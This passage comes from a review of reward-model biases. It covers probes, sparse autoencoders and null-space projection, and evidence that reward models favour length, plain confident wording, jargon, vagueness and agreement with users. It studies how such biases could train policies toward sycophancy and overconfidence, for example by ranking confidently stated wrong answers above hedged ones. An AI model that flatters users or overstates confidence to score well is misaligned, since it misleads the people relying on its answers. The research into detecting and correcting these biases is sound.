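so that whatever these neurons register about format cannot favour either response. This is a causal test, and its results were mixed. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, the intervention touched 1.7% of the neurons. Among pairs of the kind used to train policies, the response with more exclamation marks had won 67.6% of the time and now won 61.9%. The longer response went from 54.9% to 51.7%. In FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter model, nothing much changed, and the longer response still won 63% of the time.

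Shinoda and colleagues suggest that they intervened on too few neurons in FsfairX, under 0.1% of the total. Another possibility is that the model's preference for length depends on neurons that correlate less closely with length. Most of the neurons they selected were in early layers, which fits the idea that networks detect surface form early, but they chose neurons for how closely they tracked format, not for their influence on the score.

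### Probes and null-space projection

A sparse autoencoder proposes internal features without being told what to look for. An examiner who already has a feature in mind can use a linear probe, which is much cheaper. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use the difference-of-means version. They collect the final-layer activations $h^+$ of responses that have the feature and $h^-$ of responses that lack it, and take the direction between the two averages:

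$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}.$$

Their probe for expressed uncertainty, for instance, comes from pairs of responses that give the same answer to the same question, one stating it flatly and the other opening with "I'm not entirely sure". Averaging cancels whatever the two groups have in common, but the probe also picks up any unintended systematic difference between them.

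Null-space projection then removes the direction from an activation:

$$h_{\mathrm{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $p$, and a smaller $\alpha$ removes only part of it. To null several probes together, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular to one another, so that no shared component is subtracted twice.

Because the probe sits just before the output, its effect is easy to work out. If the last step is a weighted sum, $r = w\cdot h + b$, nulling changes the score to

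$$r_{\mathrm{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p).$$

The amount removed is the product of $p\cdot h$, which is how strongly this response registers along the direction, and $w\cdot p$, which is how much the reward model's score changes per unit along it. Suppose that for agreement $w\cdot p = 0.5$, and that an agreeing comment on the café plan has $p\cdot h = 3$ while a blunt one has $p\cdot h = 1$. Agreement then contributes 1.5 to the first score and 0.5 to the second, so nulling it reduces the gap between them by one point.

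If $w\cdot p$ were zero, the reward model would still represent agreement, but its score would not depend on it. This is probably common, because a reward model starts out as a language model and represents many concepts that its score may never use. Finding a probe that detects flattery is therefore weak evidence that the score relies on flattery. Testing for reliance requires nulling the probe's direction and checking whether the score changes.

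Fein and colleagues call their method mechanistic only in the sense that removing a direction measurably changes the reward. They don't claim to explain how the network computes the reward. Removing directions worked for length and confident wording, but they could not reduce deference to mistaken users without making other results worse, including agreement with users who were right. Lamparth and colleagues later confirmed that removing the length direction weakens the link between score and length in all five reward models tested, though one of the models then did worse on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark.

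### Whether the names are right

Ablating internal feature 11612 can show that the reward model's score depends on it. The examiner also has to know what the feature represents to learn anything about approval or benefit, and its label is usually a guess based on a handful of examples.

In *SAFER*, for example, the top-ranked internal feature, number 1472, is labeled as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its $s_i$ is +0.59, which means it is more active in the responses that raters chose as safer. The score would fit better if the feature represented responses that name a harm in order to reject it. Shi and colleagues compared safety ratings from GPT-4o and people on 500 internal features, and the ratings were identical for over 80% of them. But GPT-4o and the people read the same examples, so their agreement does little to rule out that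 the examples were misleading.

Predictions are a better test of a feature's description. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which a language model drafts a description from some examples, then predicts which new texts will activate the feature. Riggs and Brinkmann's hand-written prompts were a stricter test, because the feature's name had to predict a change in the score. The film titles and famous names failed that test, which is a reason to use it.

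A name can pass the first kind of test and still be wrong if the new texts share a confound with the old ones. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues give an example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. A selected set of the autoencoder's features separated the two groups cleanly, scoring 0.79 on a measure of cluster separation with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features. The selected features could easily be mistaken for features of good reasoning.

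The researchers then tried to separate the groups without using activations. Their measure was the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A simple classifier based on words and phrases scored 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. A classifier that used only the solution's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it boxed a final answer scored about 0.70, though with a wide margin of error. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others. So the internal features largely tracked whether a solution was finished. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all, which suggests that the first autoencoder had become specific to the two sets of solutions.

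Nagilla and colleagues studied a language model rather than a reward model, ran each experiment once, and did no ablations. Their warning still applies to any method that selects internal features by comparing preferred with dispreferred responses, as *SAFER* does. It may also apply to SARM, because the internal feature that GPT-4o named "calculations and programming" has one of the larger published weights, and two of its three sample texts end in a boxed answer.

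Ablation alone cannot show what an internal feature represents. If the feature tracks finished solutions and the reward model scores finished solutions higher, ablating the feature lowers the score regardless of its label. It would help to test a counterfactual pair, two versions of one solution that differ only in whether the final answer is boxed, and check whether the feature's activation differs between them.

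### Reading high-scoring responses instead

A commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post asked whether they could have found the same things by reading responses that scored well, guessing what these had in common, and editing a few to check. The commenter thought developers already worked this way, and noted that it had been enough to discover the preference for length. Riggs had not run the comparison and did not expect his current method to find every spurious feature in a large dataset.

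Later evidence mostly supports the commenter on discovery. Wang and colleagues' pipeline found triple spacing and invented quotations using only text and scores, and the word-based classifier in Nagilla and colleagues' study did much of what the internal features did. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows one clear advantage of internal access. In the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a classifier using a sparse autoencoder's features detected preference-flipping paraphrases of HH responses with 95% accuracy, while one using the raw activations got 51%, which is chance. But the researchers trained the feature-based classifier on examples of such paraphrases, so it recognises a kind of failure that someone has already produced.

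Riggs's better argument was that internal features can help isolate an effect. An examiner with a list of the features that matter to the score can check which of them a rewrite has changed by accident, such as one that responds to a final full stop. This would help with the mental health suggestion in Wang and colleagues' conspiracy prompts. The examiner could ablate the features that respond to any added sentence, whatever its content, and see how much of the gain in score remained.

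Ablation has a problem similar to the rewriter's. Subtracting one internal feature can leave the later layers with activations that no actual text would produce, and Riggs and Brinkmann say they don't know what edit to a response would be equivalent to the subtraction. Edited responses are at least real text that a policy could write and a reward model could score.

The two methods therefore make different errors, so it is worth running both. Suppose that rewriting the café comment to agree with the owner raises its score by 1.0, and that ablating every internal feature for agreement lowers it by 0.6. The remaining 0.4 could come from extra length or a warmer tone that the rewriter added, or from agreement that the autoencoder failed to capture. If ablating the features for length removes another 0.3, the rewriter's additions become the more likely explanation. If ablating the features on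 the examiner's list removes none of the 0.4, she still has that much of the reward model's preference to explain.

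## What reward models have been found to reward: length, confidence and flattery

Length was one of the first features researchers suspected reward models of favouring for its own sake. Developers have since tried to train out that preference, and they seem to have overcorrected, so that several recent reward models favour shorter responses.

### Length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, where a correct solution stays correct at any length. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words), then had the same model expand the correct one to 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored each version of the correct solution above the wrong one. A reward model unaffected by length would do equally well with both versions.

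| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the solutions have similar lengths, so it evidently can't do the maths, and its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution is long comes from the length. The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is long. AllenAI's model scores the wrong solution above the long correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% for the short correct one. A grade-school problem doesn't need a 477-word solution, so a model could reasonably score the long correct solution below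 the short one, but scoring it below a wrong one is harder to defend.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers curated to remove the preference for verbosity. A reward model can fit such data by learning either that length is irrelevant or that padding is bad, and the comparisons may not distinguish the two. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not train the same model with and without the curation, and DeBERTa also differs from the others in architecture and age. The rewriter may also have introduced mistakes while tripling the length of a solution, in which case a good reward model should give it a lower score.

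The last column of the table shows the effect of removing the length direction by null-space projection. A step along that direction raises the score in DeBERTa and lowers it in the newer models, so removing it lowers the scores of long solutions in DeBERTa and raises them in the newer models. The gap between short and long solutions nearly closes in DeBERTa and narrows a lot in three of the newer models, but hardly changes in Skywork-V2 Llama 8B. These results don't rule out mistakes by the rewriter, because a direction computed from long and short versions would pick up any systematic difference between them.

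The researchers then applied the correction to RewardBench 2, a benchmark with much more varied prompts. The correlation between length and score in DeBERTa fell from 0.611 to 0.067, even though they had found the length direction using only maths problems. In AllenAI's model the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, because the correction removed a penalty on length.

Before the correction, all four newer models' scores correlated positively with length, with correlations from 0.267 to 0.465. A model that penalises length can still show a positive correlation, because long responses often contain more useful material, which the model can score highly while penalising padding. These correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, using prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the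 correlation across the five models was only 0.10, and correcting with fresh length directions reduced it to 0.04. On the maths problems, the correction raised the accuracy of the response that best-of-64 selected from 62.1% to 62.8%, a small gain given how large the bias looked in the table.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to describe the newer models as simply penalising length. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of responses that people have ranked. To test length, a language model rewrites the worse response to be longer and the better one to be shorter, and the benchmark measures how many of a reward model's originally correct preferences flip. The AllenAI model that penalised long maths solutions most heavily had the highest flip rate of the seven reward models tested, at 38.2%, so it often favoured the longer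 response on these prompts. Some of those flips may be justified, because shortening a good answer can remove something useful, but the direction of a length preference clearly depends on the prompts used in the audit.

Rewarding length is right when the extra words help the user, such as by explaining a step that a learner would have missed. The maths test cannot measure this benefit because the short solutions were already complete. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that length is harder to weigh against correctness in open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

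### Hedged and plainly stated answers

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat confidence, using pairs like those behind their uncertainty probe, in which the same answer appears once plainly and once after "I'm not entirely sure". The questions came from four benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. In their view, a reward model competent at a task should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. A hedge on a wrong answer helps the user by warning them to check it.

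A reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated plainly, but the models did the reverse in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a trivia benchmark. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B chose the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 1% of the time in maths and at most 10% of the time elsewhere.

Hedging could also make a reward model score a correct answer below a wrong one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. In maths, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B ranked a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one 26.5% of the time.

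It is right to reward confidence when the answer is correct, since a user may waste time checking a correct answer that is hedged, or may discard it. A reward model could therefore have a good reason to prefer plain statements when it can tell that the answer is right. But on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B's preference for plain statements hardly depended on whether it recognised the answer as correct. It preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't.

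With the hedging direction removed, the same model now preferred the plain version 65.4% of the time on questions it got right and 33.7% on questions it got wrong. So the model contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general preference for plain statements had outweighed it. The average drop in accuracy from hedging a correct answer also shrank to within four points of zero for every model.

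These results all concern one stock phrase in front of a short answer. As a wider check, Fein and colleagues looked at the 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where removing the direction changed which response won. GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as somewhat more uncertain than the old ones, at 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the direction captures more than that phrase, though the difference is modest.

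In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average lead of chosen responses over rejected ones on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. Accuracy figures don't show this side effect, because no Skywork model's accuracy changed by as much as a percentage point. Training a policy on the corrected scores with the same $\beta$ would push it far less strongly toward good responses of every kind, so a developer would have to lower $\beta$ to compensate.

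### Stated levels of confidence

A language model can also state its confidence as a number or a level. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of good and bad responses, added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each response. When two copies of the same response had different scores, the reward models of the time consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. The models chose the bad response over the good one much more often when the bad one had a high score and the good one had a low score.

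The 2026 results are somewhat better. Fein and colleagues appended a low, medium or high confidence level to each correct answer and noted which version scored highest. They then correlated that level with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, 0.27 for AllenAI's model, 0.18 for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B, and close to zero for the smallest Skywork model and DeBERTa. The confidence level that the larger models favoured therefore depended at least partly on whether they could identify the correct answer.

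That makes the preference harder to remove cleanly. Removing all of the confidence directions doubled the correlation for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B, to 0.39, but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B. Removing half of them left the Llama model's correlation unchanged and raised the AllenAI model's to 0.33. In the better-calibrated models, the directions evidently contain information about correctness as well as the bias.

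Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training. They found that the trained models mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions' stated confidence was more spread out. Training with PPO generally improved accuracy but increased calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

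The prompts in that PPO training did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little opportunity to affect the policy directly. The policy's overconfidence could have come from a more general reward for assertive answers, or from some other effect of training.

Better evidence comes from changing the reward. In one of their methods, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Another method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. Let $\hat r$ be the score of an answer with the confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ a running average of such scores, and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy receives

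$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the policy's stated confidence is 90%. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

Both methods reduced calibration error across six datasets and two families of language model, with accuracy about the same or better. On grade-school maths, fine-tuning the reward model lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 policy by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues also trained a policy on the prompts that ask for confidence but kept the original reward model. That policy was less well calibrated than the ones trained with a corrected reward, so correcting the reward helped beyond practice at stating confidence. Neither method uses answer keys. Both assume that a response deserves confidence if raters or the reward model favour it,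 which would teach a policy to be confident in wrong answers that are rated highly.

### Vagueness and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether four reward models trained on the 2024 version of the Skywork data favor length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 counterfactual pairs of responses. They reported how often a reward model chose the response with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from the human majority. They tested jargon with questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and vagueness with questions about language technology research, which call for specific answers.

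Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was only about 15% for lists. The models chose the response formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred lists about as often. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs and favored both features much more than people did.

The people in the study did not favour vague or jargon-filled answers nearly as much as the reward models did, which complicates the idea that reward models simply learn what pleases raters. The models were departing from human approval and, presumably, from what benefits users. The training comparisons only weakly explain the preference for jargon. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

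Technical language and vagueness can both be appropriate. A haematologist asking about a clotting disorder wants the technical terms, and a beginner may get more from a broad overview than from one precise claim. In the vagueness result, a vague response is also defined as making many general claims and a specific one as making a few concrete claims, so some of the preference may be for covering more points. Zhou and colleagues tested nearly the opposite of vagueness by adding specific details and technical terms to the worse response, which flipped between 7.8% and 38.2% of correct preferences. A reward model that scores responses for seeming thorough could well be susceptible to both vagueness and added detail.

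Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce reward models' disagreement with people by fine-tuning on altered training pairs. For each feature, they took pairs in which neither response had it, added it to the rejected response, and kept that response labeled as rejected. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. General accuracy almost did not change.

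### Flattery

Flattery means praising the user or their work, and agreement means endorsing something the user claims. A response to the café plan can call it exciting and still point out that it leaves out rent, or it can coldly agree that the café will make a profit by the third month. Praise may be good for the user when the work deserves it or when a discouraged beginner needs a reason to continue, while agreement is good for them when the claim is true.

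The available tests mostly don't separate flattery from agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and rewrote responses to be more sycophantic. Their sample rewrite for a question about exercise includes "You're absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful, which both praises the user and endorses the user's framing. JudgeBiasBench has a single category for responses that agree with or flatter the user.

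With that limitation, the result for reward models is milder than the paper's title suggests. The reward models chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. That isn't far from the 50% expected if both chose at random, and a majority of three people is rather noisy when people are evenly divided. So the study gives little reason to think that these reward models value flattery more than raters do.

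Retraining against sycophancy increased the disagreement to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection because the reward models were already more conservative than people. This is fair if human approval is the standard. But if some people chose the flattering response because it was pleasant to read, a reward model that scores it lower might serve users better while doing worse on this measure.

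The three AI judges in the same study are more concerning because they favoured sycophantic responses much more than people did. Training a policy on the verdicts of judges like these would strongly reward flattery.

### When the better response lacks the feature

A reward model may prefer a confident tone when everything else is equal and still choose a hesitant response that is clearly better. JudgeBiasBench tests whether reward models choose the better response when the worse one has more of a feature such as confidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both responses in a ranked pair, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. Zhou and colleagues keep the rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro judges that the original ranking still holds. The flip rates for four of the seven reward models are below.

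| Reward model | Length | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, version 0.2 (2024) | 22.2% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B (2025) | 15.5% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 38.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| GRM Llama 8B | 21.4% | 28.1% | 16.6% |

The two Skywork models are useful to compare because they come from the same developer and both use Llama 3.1 8B. Better training data seems to have made the newer one much less prone to errors caused by an assertive tone and somewhat less prone to errors caused by length, but it did not reduce sycophancy.

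Skywork-V2 Llama 8B flips on only 6.3% of the assertiveness pairs in JudgeBiasBench, yet in Fein and colleagues' test it almost always preferred a plain answer to a hedged one. These results are compatible because the better response in JudgeBiasBench usually has a large lead, about nine points on average for this model, which a change of tone seldom overturns. AI judges show the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the three that tended to choose sycophantic responses when the content was otherwise the same, but sycophancy flipped only 8.1% of its correct preferences in JudgeBiasBench.

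A low flip rate is weak evidence that a policy won't learn a bias, because training responds to every difference in score, including those too small to flip a ranking. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.6 points to a response's score. That would rarely outweigh a nine-point difference in quality. But the responses a policy could give are often about equal in quality, and with $\beta = 0.5$, the extra 0.6 points multiply the odds of the assertive one by 3.3.

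The flip rates could also overstate or understate a feature's effect. A rewrite disturbs scores in many small ways, so some close pairs would flip whatever the feature. Across all the features tested, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, a net loss of only 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. The filter could make the rates too low, because Zhou and colleagues discard any pair whose assertive rewrite fools Gemini 2.5 Pro, and such pairs may be the kind that would fool a reward model too.

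### Correcting several features at once

Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction worked for length and hedging but not for agreement. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, got broader improvements with a closely related method. They edit the weights $w$ of the final weighted sum instead of the activations $h$. For a feature with direction $C$, the new weights are

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C .$$

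The published formula adds a small constant to the denominator. Multiplying by $h$ shows that the effect on the score has the same form as in null-space projection, with $\lambda$ replacing $\alpha$. The improvements must therefore come from the choice of direction, the strength of each edit and the combination of edits.

To find the directions, Liu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder with one internal feature assigned in advance to each of seven properties, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For most of these features, ordinary response pairs determine what the feature tracks, and rewrites that add or remove the property determine its direction. Hedging relies on ordinary pairs alone. $C$ is the direction in which activations vary with the internal feature. Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ separately for each property, making the edit as strong as possible without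 losing more than a set amount of accuracy on held-out comparisons. On a new dataset, their method applies the edits for the properties that most affect the scores, without using the correct rankings.

Across five reward models, the combined edits raised accuracy on the seven stylistic categories of JudgeBiasBench from 67.0% to 73.9%. They also raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8% on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. But because the shorter response is the preferred one in every pair, a reward model that had started to penalise length would also score well on this set. The maths results show that this is a real risk. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, and testing on a matching set in which people preferred the longer response would give more.

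Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, once with the original reward model and once with the edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the results. With the original, Qwen's responses grew from 274 words to 331 and its sycophancy rating rose from 0.06 to 0.08. With the edited version, its responses grew to only 285 words and the rating fell to 0.04. Llama's sycophancy rating rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the original and fell to 0.03 with the edited version. Compared with the original, the edited version produced higher-quality responses in Qwen and responses of about the same quality in Llama.

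These ratings are all low, and they don't show that a linear edit can remove a preference for agreement or flattery. The edited reward model combined several corrections, so those for length or confidence could have caused the change. For example, a policy that stops padding its answers may also drop the compliments it used as padding.

The table below lists these features. "Older" covers reward models from 2023 and 2024, plus the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, and "newer" covers the Skywork-V2 and AllenAI models.

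| Feature | Older reward models | Newer reward models | Does a linear correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewarded, strongly in DeBERTa | Penalised in padded maths solutions; often rewarded on general prompts | Mostly; it narrows the gap in four of five models |
| Plain statement over hedging | Rewarded | Rewarded strongly, even for wrong answers | Yes, for the phrase tested |
| High stated confidence | Rewarded whatever the quality of the answer | Partly matched to correctness in the larger models | In some models, if the strength is right |
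| Vagueness | Rewarded far more than people reward it | Not tested in these studies | Not tested; retraining helps |
| Jargon | Rewarded far more than people reward it | Not tested on its own | Not tested; retraining helps |
| Flattery (praise) | No more than people reward it, in tests that include agreement | Some susceptibility, in tests that include agreement | Unclear |
| Agreement with a claim | Rewarded whether the user is right or wrong | Still rewarded, less often when the user is wrong | No; it also reduces agreement with users who are right |

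## Where a reward model's preferences come from: raters, base models and shortcuts

Suppose a reward model scores comments on the café plan one point higher when they agree with the owner. Raters may have chosen those comments because they liked the agreement. The base model, the language model that developers turned into the reward model, may already have favoured agreement. Or raters may have chosen comments for their good advice, and those comments also happened to agree with the owner, so the reward model learned to use agreement as a shortcut for predicting the raters' choices.

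This reward model pushes a policy trained on it toward agreement by the same amount, wherever its preference for agreement came from. But the policy is being pushed toward the raters' approval only if the raters liked the agreement. The theorem Shapira and colleagues use to link rater bias to policy drift likewise starts from what raters prefer. The source of the preference also affects how to remove it, since replacing the raters won't help much if they never had the preference.

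### What raters chose

The best-known evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which showed that five AI assistants of the time were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made responses less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgments were likely part of the cause.

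*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also used a less sycophantic reward model for comparison. According to the paper's online summary, this was the Claude 2 reward model with an explicit user request for the most truthful answer added to the conversation. Both versions therefore had the same raters, comparisons and base model. If the added text makes the scores favor truthful answers more, the reward model must already have had some information about truth that it was not using by default.

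*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the 2023 analysis as a Bayesian regression on linguistic features of responses in HH, the Anthropic dataset behind the GPT-J reward model. Such a regression can't show whether raters preferred a response because it agreed with the user or because the user was right. The 2026 paper therefore accounts for whether the user's claim is valid, and covers HH, Chatbot Arena and the newer Community Alignment dataset. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the case that raters generally reward flattery, though they may still do so in parts of the data.

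These analyses decide in advance which feature to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data propose the features. They convert the two responses in each comparison into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 internal features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature from five examples, and GPT-5 mini checks the description on other pairs. A regression then estimates how well each feature predicts the rater's choice:

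$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference between the two responses on feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, so $b_j$ measures what the feature predicts beyond length. None of this uses a reward model, so a reward model's base or training cannot have caused the results.

Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Together, the features predicted choices with 67% of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved. In a part of Community Alignment where raters explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched an active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The table lists some of the preferences most relevant to approval, with the change in a response's win rate when it has the feature.

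| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
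| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |

Raters in Community Alignment favoured optimism without critique, which is close to what the café owner would like to hear. Reddit users instead preferred responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users also favoured flippant jokes, which HH raters marked down. Preferences depend heavily on who the raters are, so a developer who mixes these datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

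The method also shows what a reward model cannot learn from a dataset. Community Alignment's responses all come from one language model prompted to express diverse values, and they differ mainly in content. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ more in tone and in whether they engage with the question. If the two responses in each comparison never differed in agreement, raters could not have expressed a preference for it, and a reward model trained on that dataset that favoured agreement must have got the preference elsewhere.

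In a much cruder analysis of HH, a reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used a text search to count the training comparisons in which a string appeared in only one of the two responses. "https://" appeared only in the preferred response 199 times and only in the rejected one 940 times. For "I don't know" the counts were 165 and 230. A Bradley-Terry model whose only features were these strings would fit the counts best by subtracting $\ln(940/199) = 1.55$ points for a web address and $\ln(230/165) = 0.33$ points for "I don't know".

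These counts show how the GPT-J reward model could have learned to penalize both strings, but they are weaker evidence of the raters' reasons. Raters may have disliked admissions of ignorance, or those responses may have been unhelpful in other ways. The reader also noted that both rules often fail on the training data. "I don't know" was in the winning response 42% of the time, so a good reward model would need to use other features to identify the exceptions. Riggs attributed the crude penalties partly to inconsistency in HH itself.

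### What the base model brings

A reward model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pretraining affects its scores. They used ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists have classified as about agency (success, freedom) or communion (love, family).

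Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the words. The effect was medium-sized.

The same difference was present in the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare them in the same terms as reward models, Christian and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy. If training with a reward turns language model $\pi_1$ into language model $\pi_2$, that reward must be

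$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward, even if nobody ever trained one into the other. Christian and colleagues weighted the log ratio by the two models' average probability for each token, so that tokens neither model would write could not dominate. For the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" came top out of some 85,000 tokens and "Love" came second from bottom, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they tried.

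To test whether the preference survives training on a lot of feedback, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from those two language models, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating the gap seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, a gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two did not close. A pair of reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

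Ranking one-word answers is very different from scoring advice about a café, and the experiment doesn't test agreement, so I would be overreading the result if I treated a preference for "Love" as a preference for flattery. Still, a reward model's preferences clearly don't all come from feedback. The base model probably has the most influence where the comparisons provide little training signal, as with freedom and love, which few raters ever have to choose between. Agreement comes up in many more comparisons, so training might leave less of the base model's preference in place.

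Writing style might seem a likely thing for a reward model to inherit. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response is of a particular language model $m$ by taking its log-probability per byte and subtracting the median for a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{m' \neq m}\frac{\log P_{m'}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}.$$

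They correlated this with their five reward models' scores for 4,800 responses. The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in size across ten language models, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

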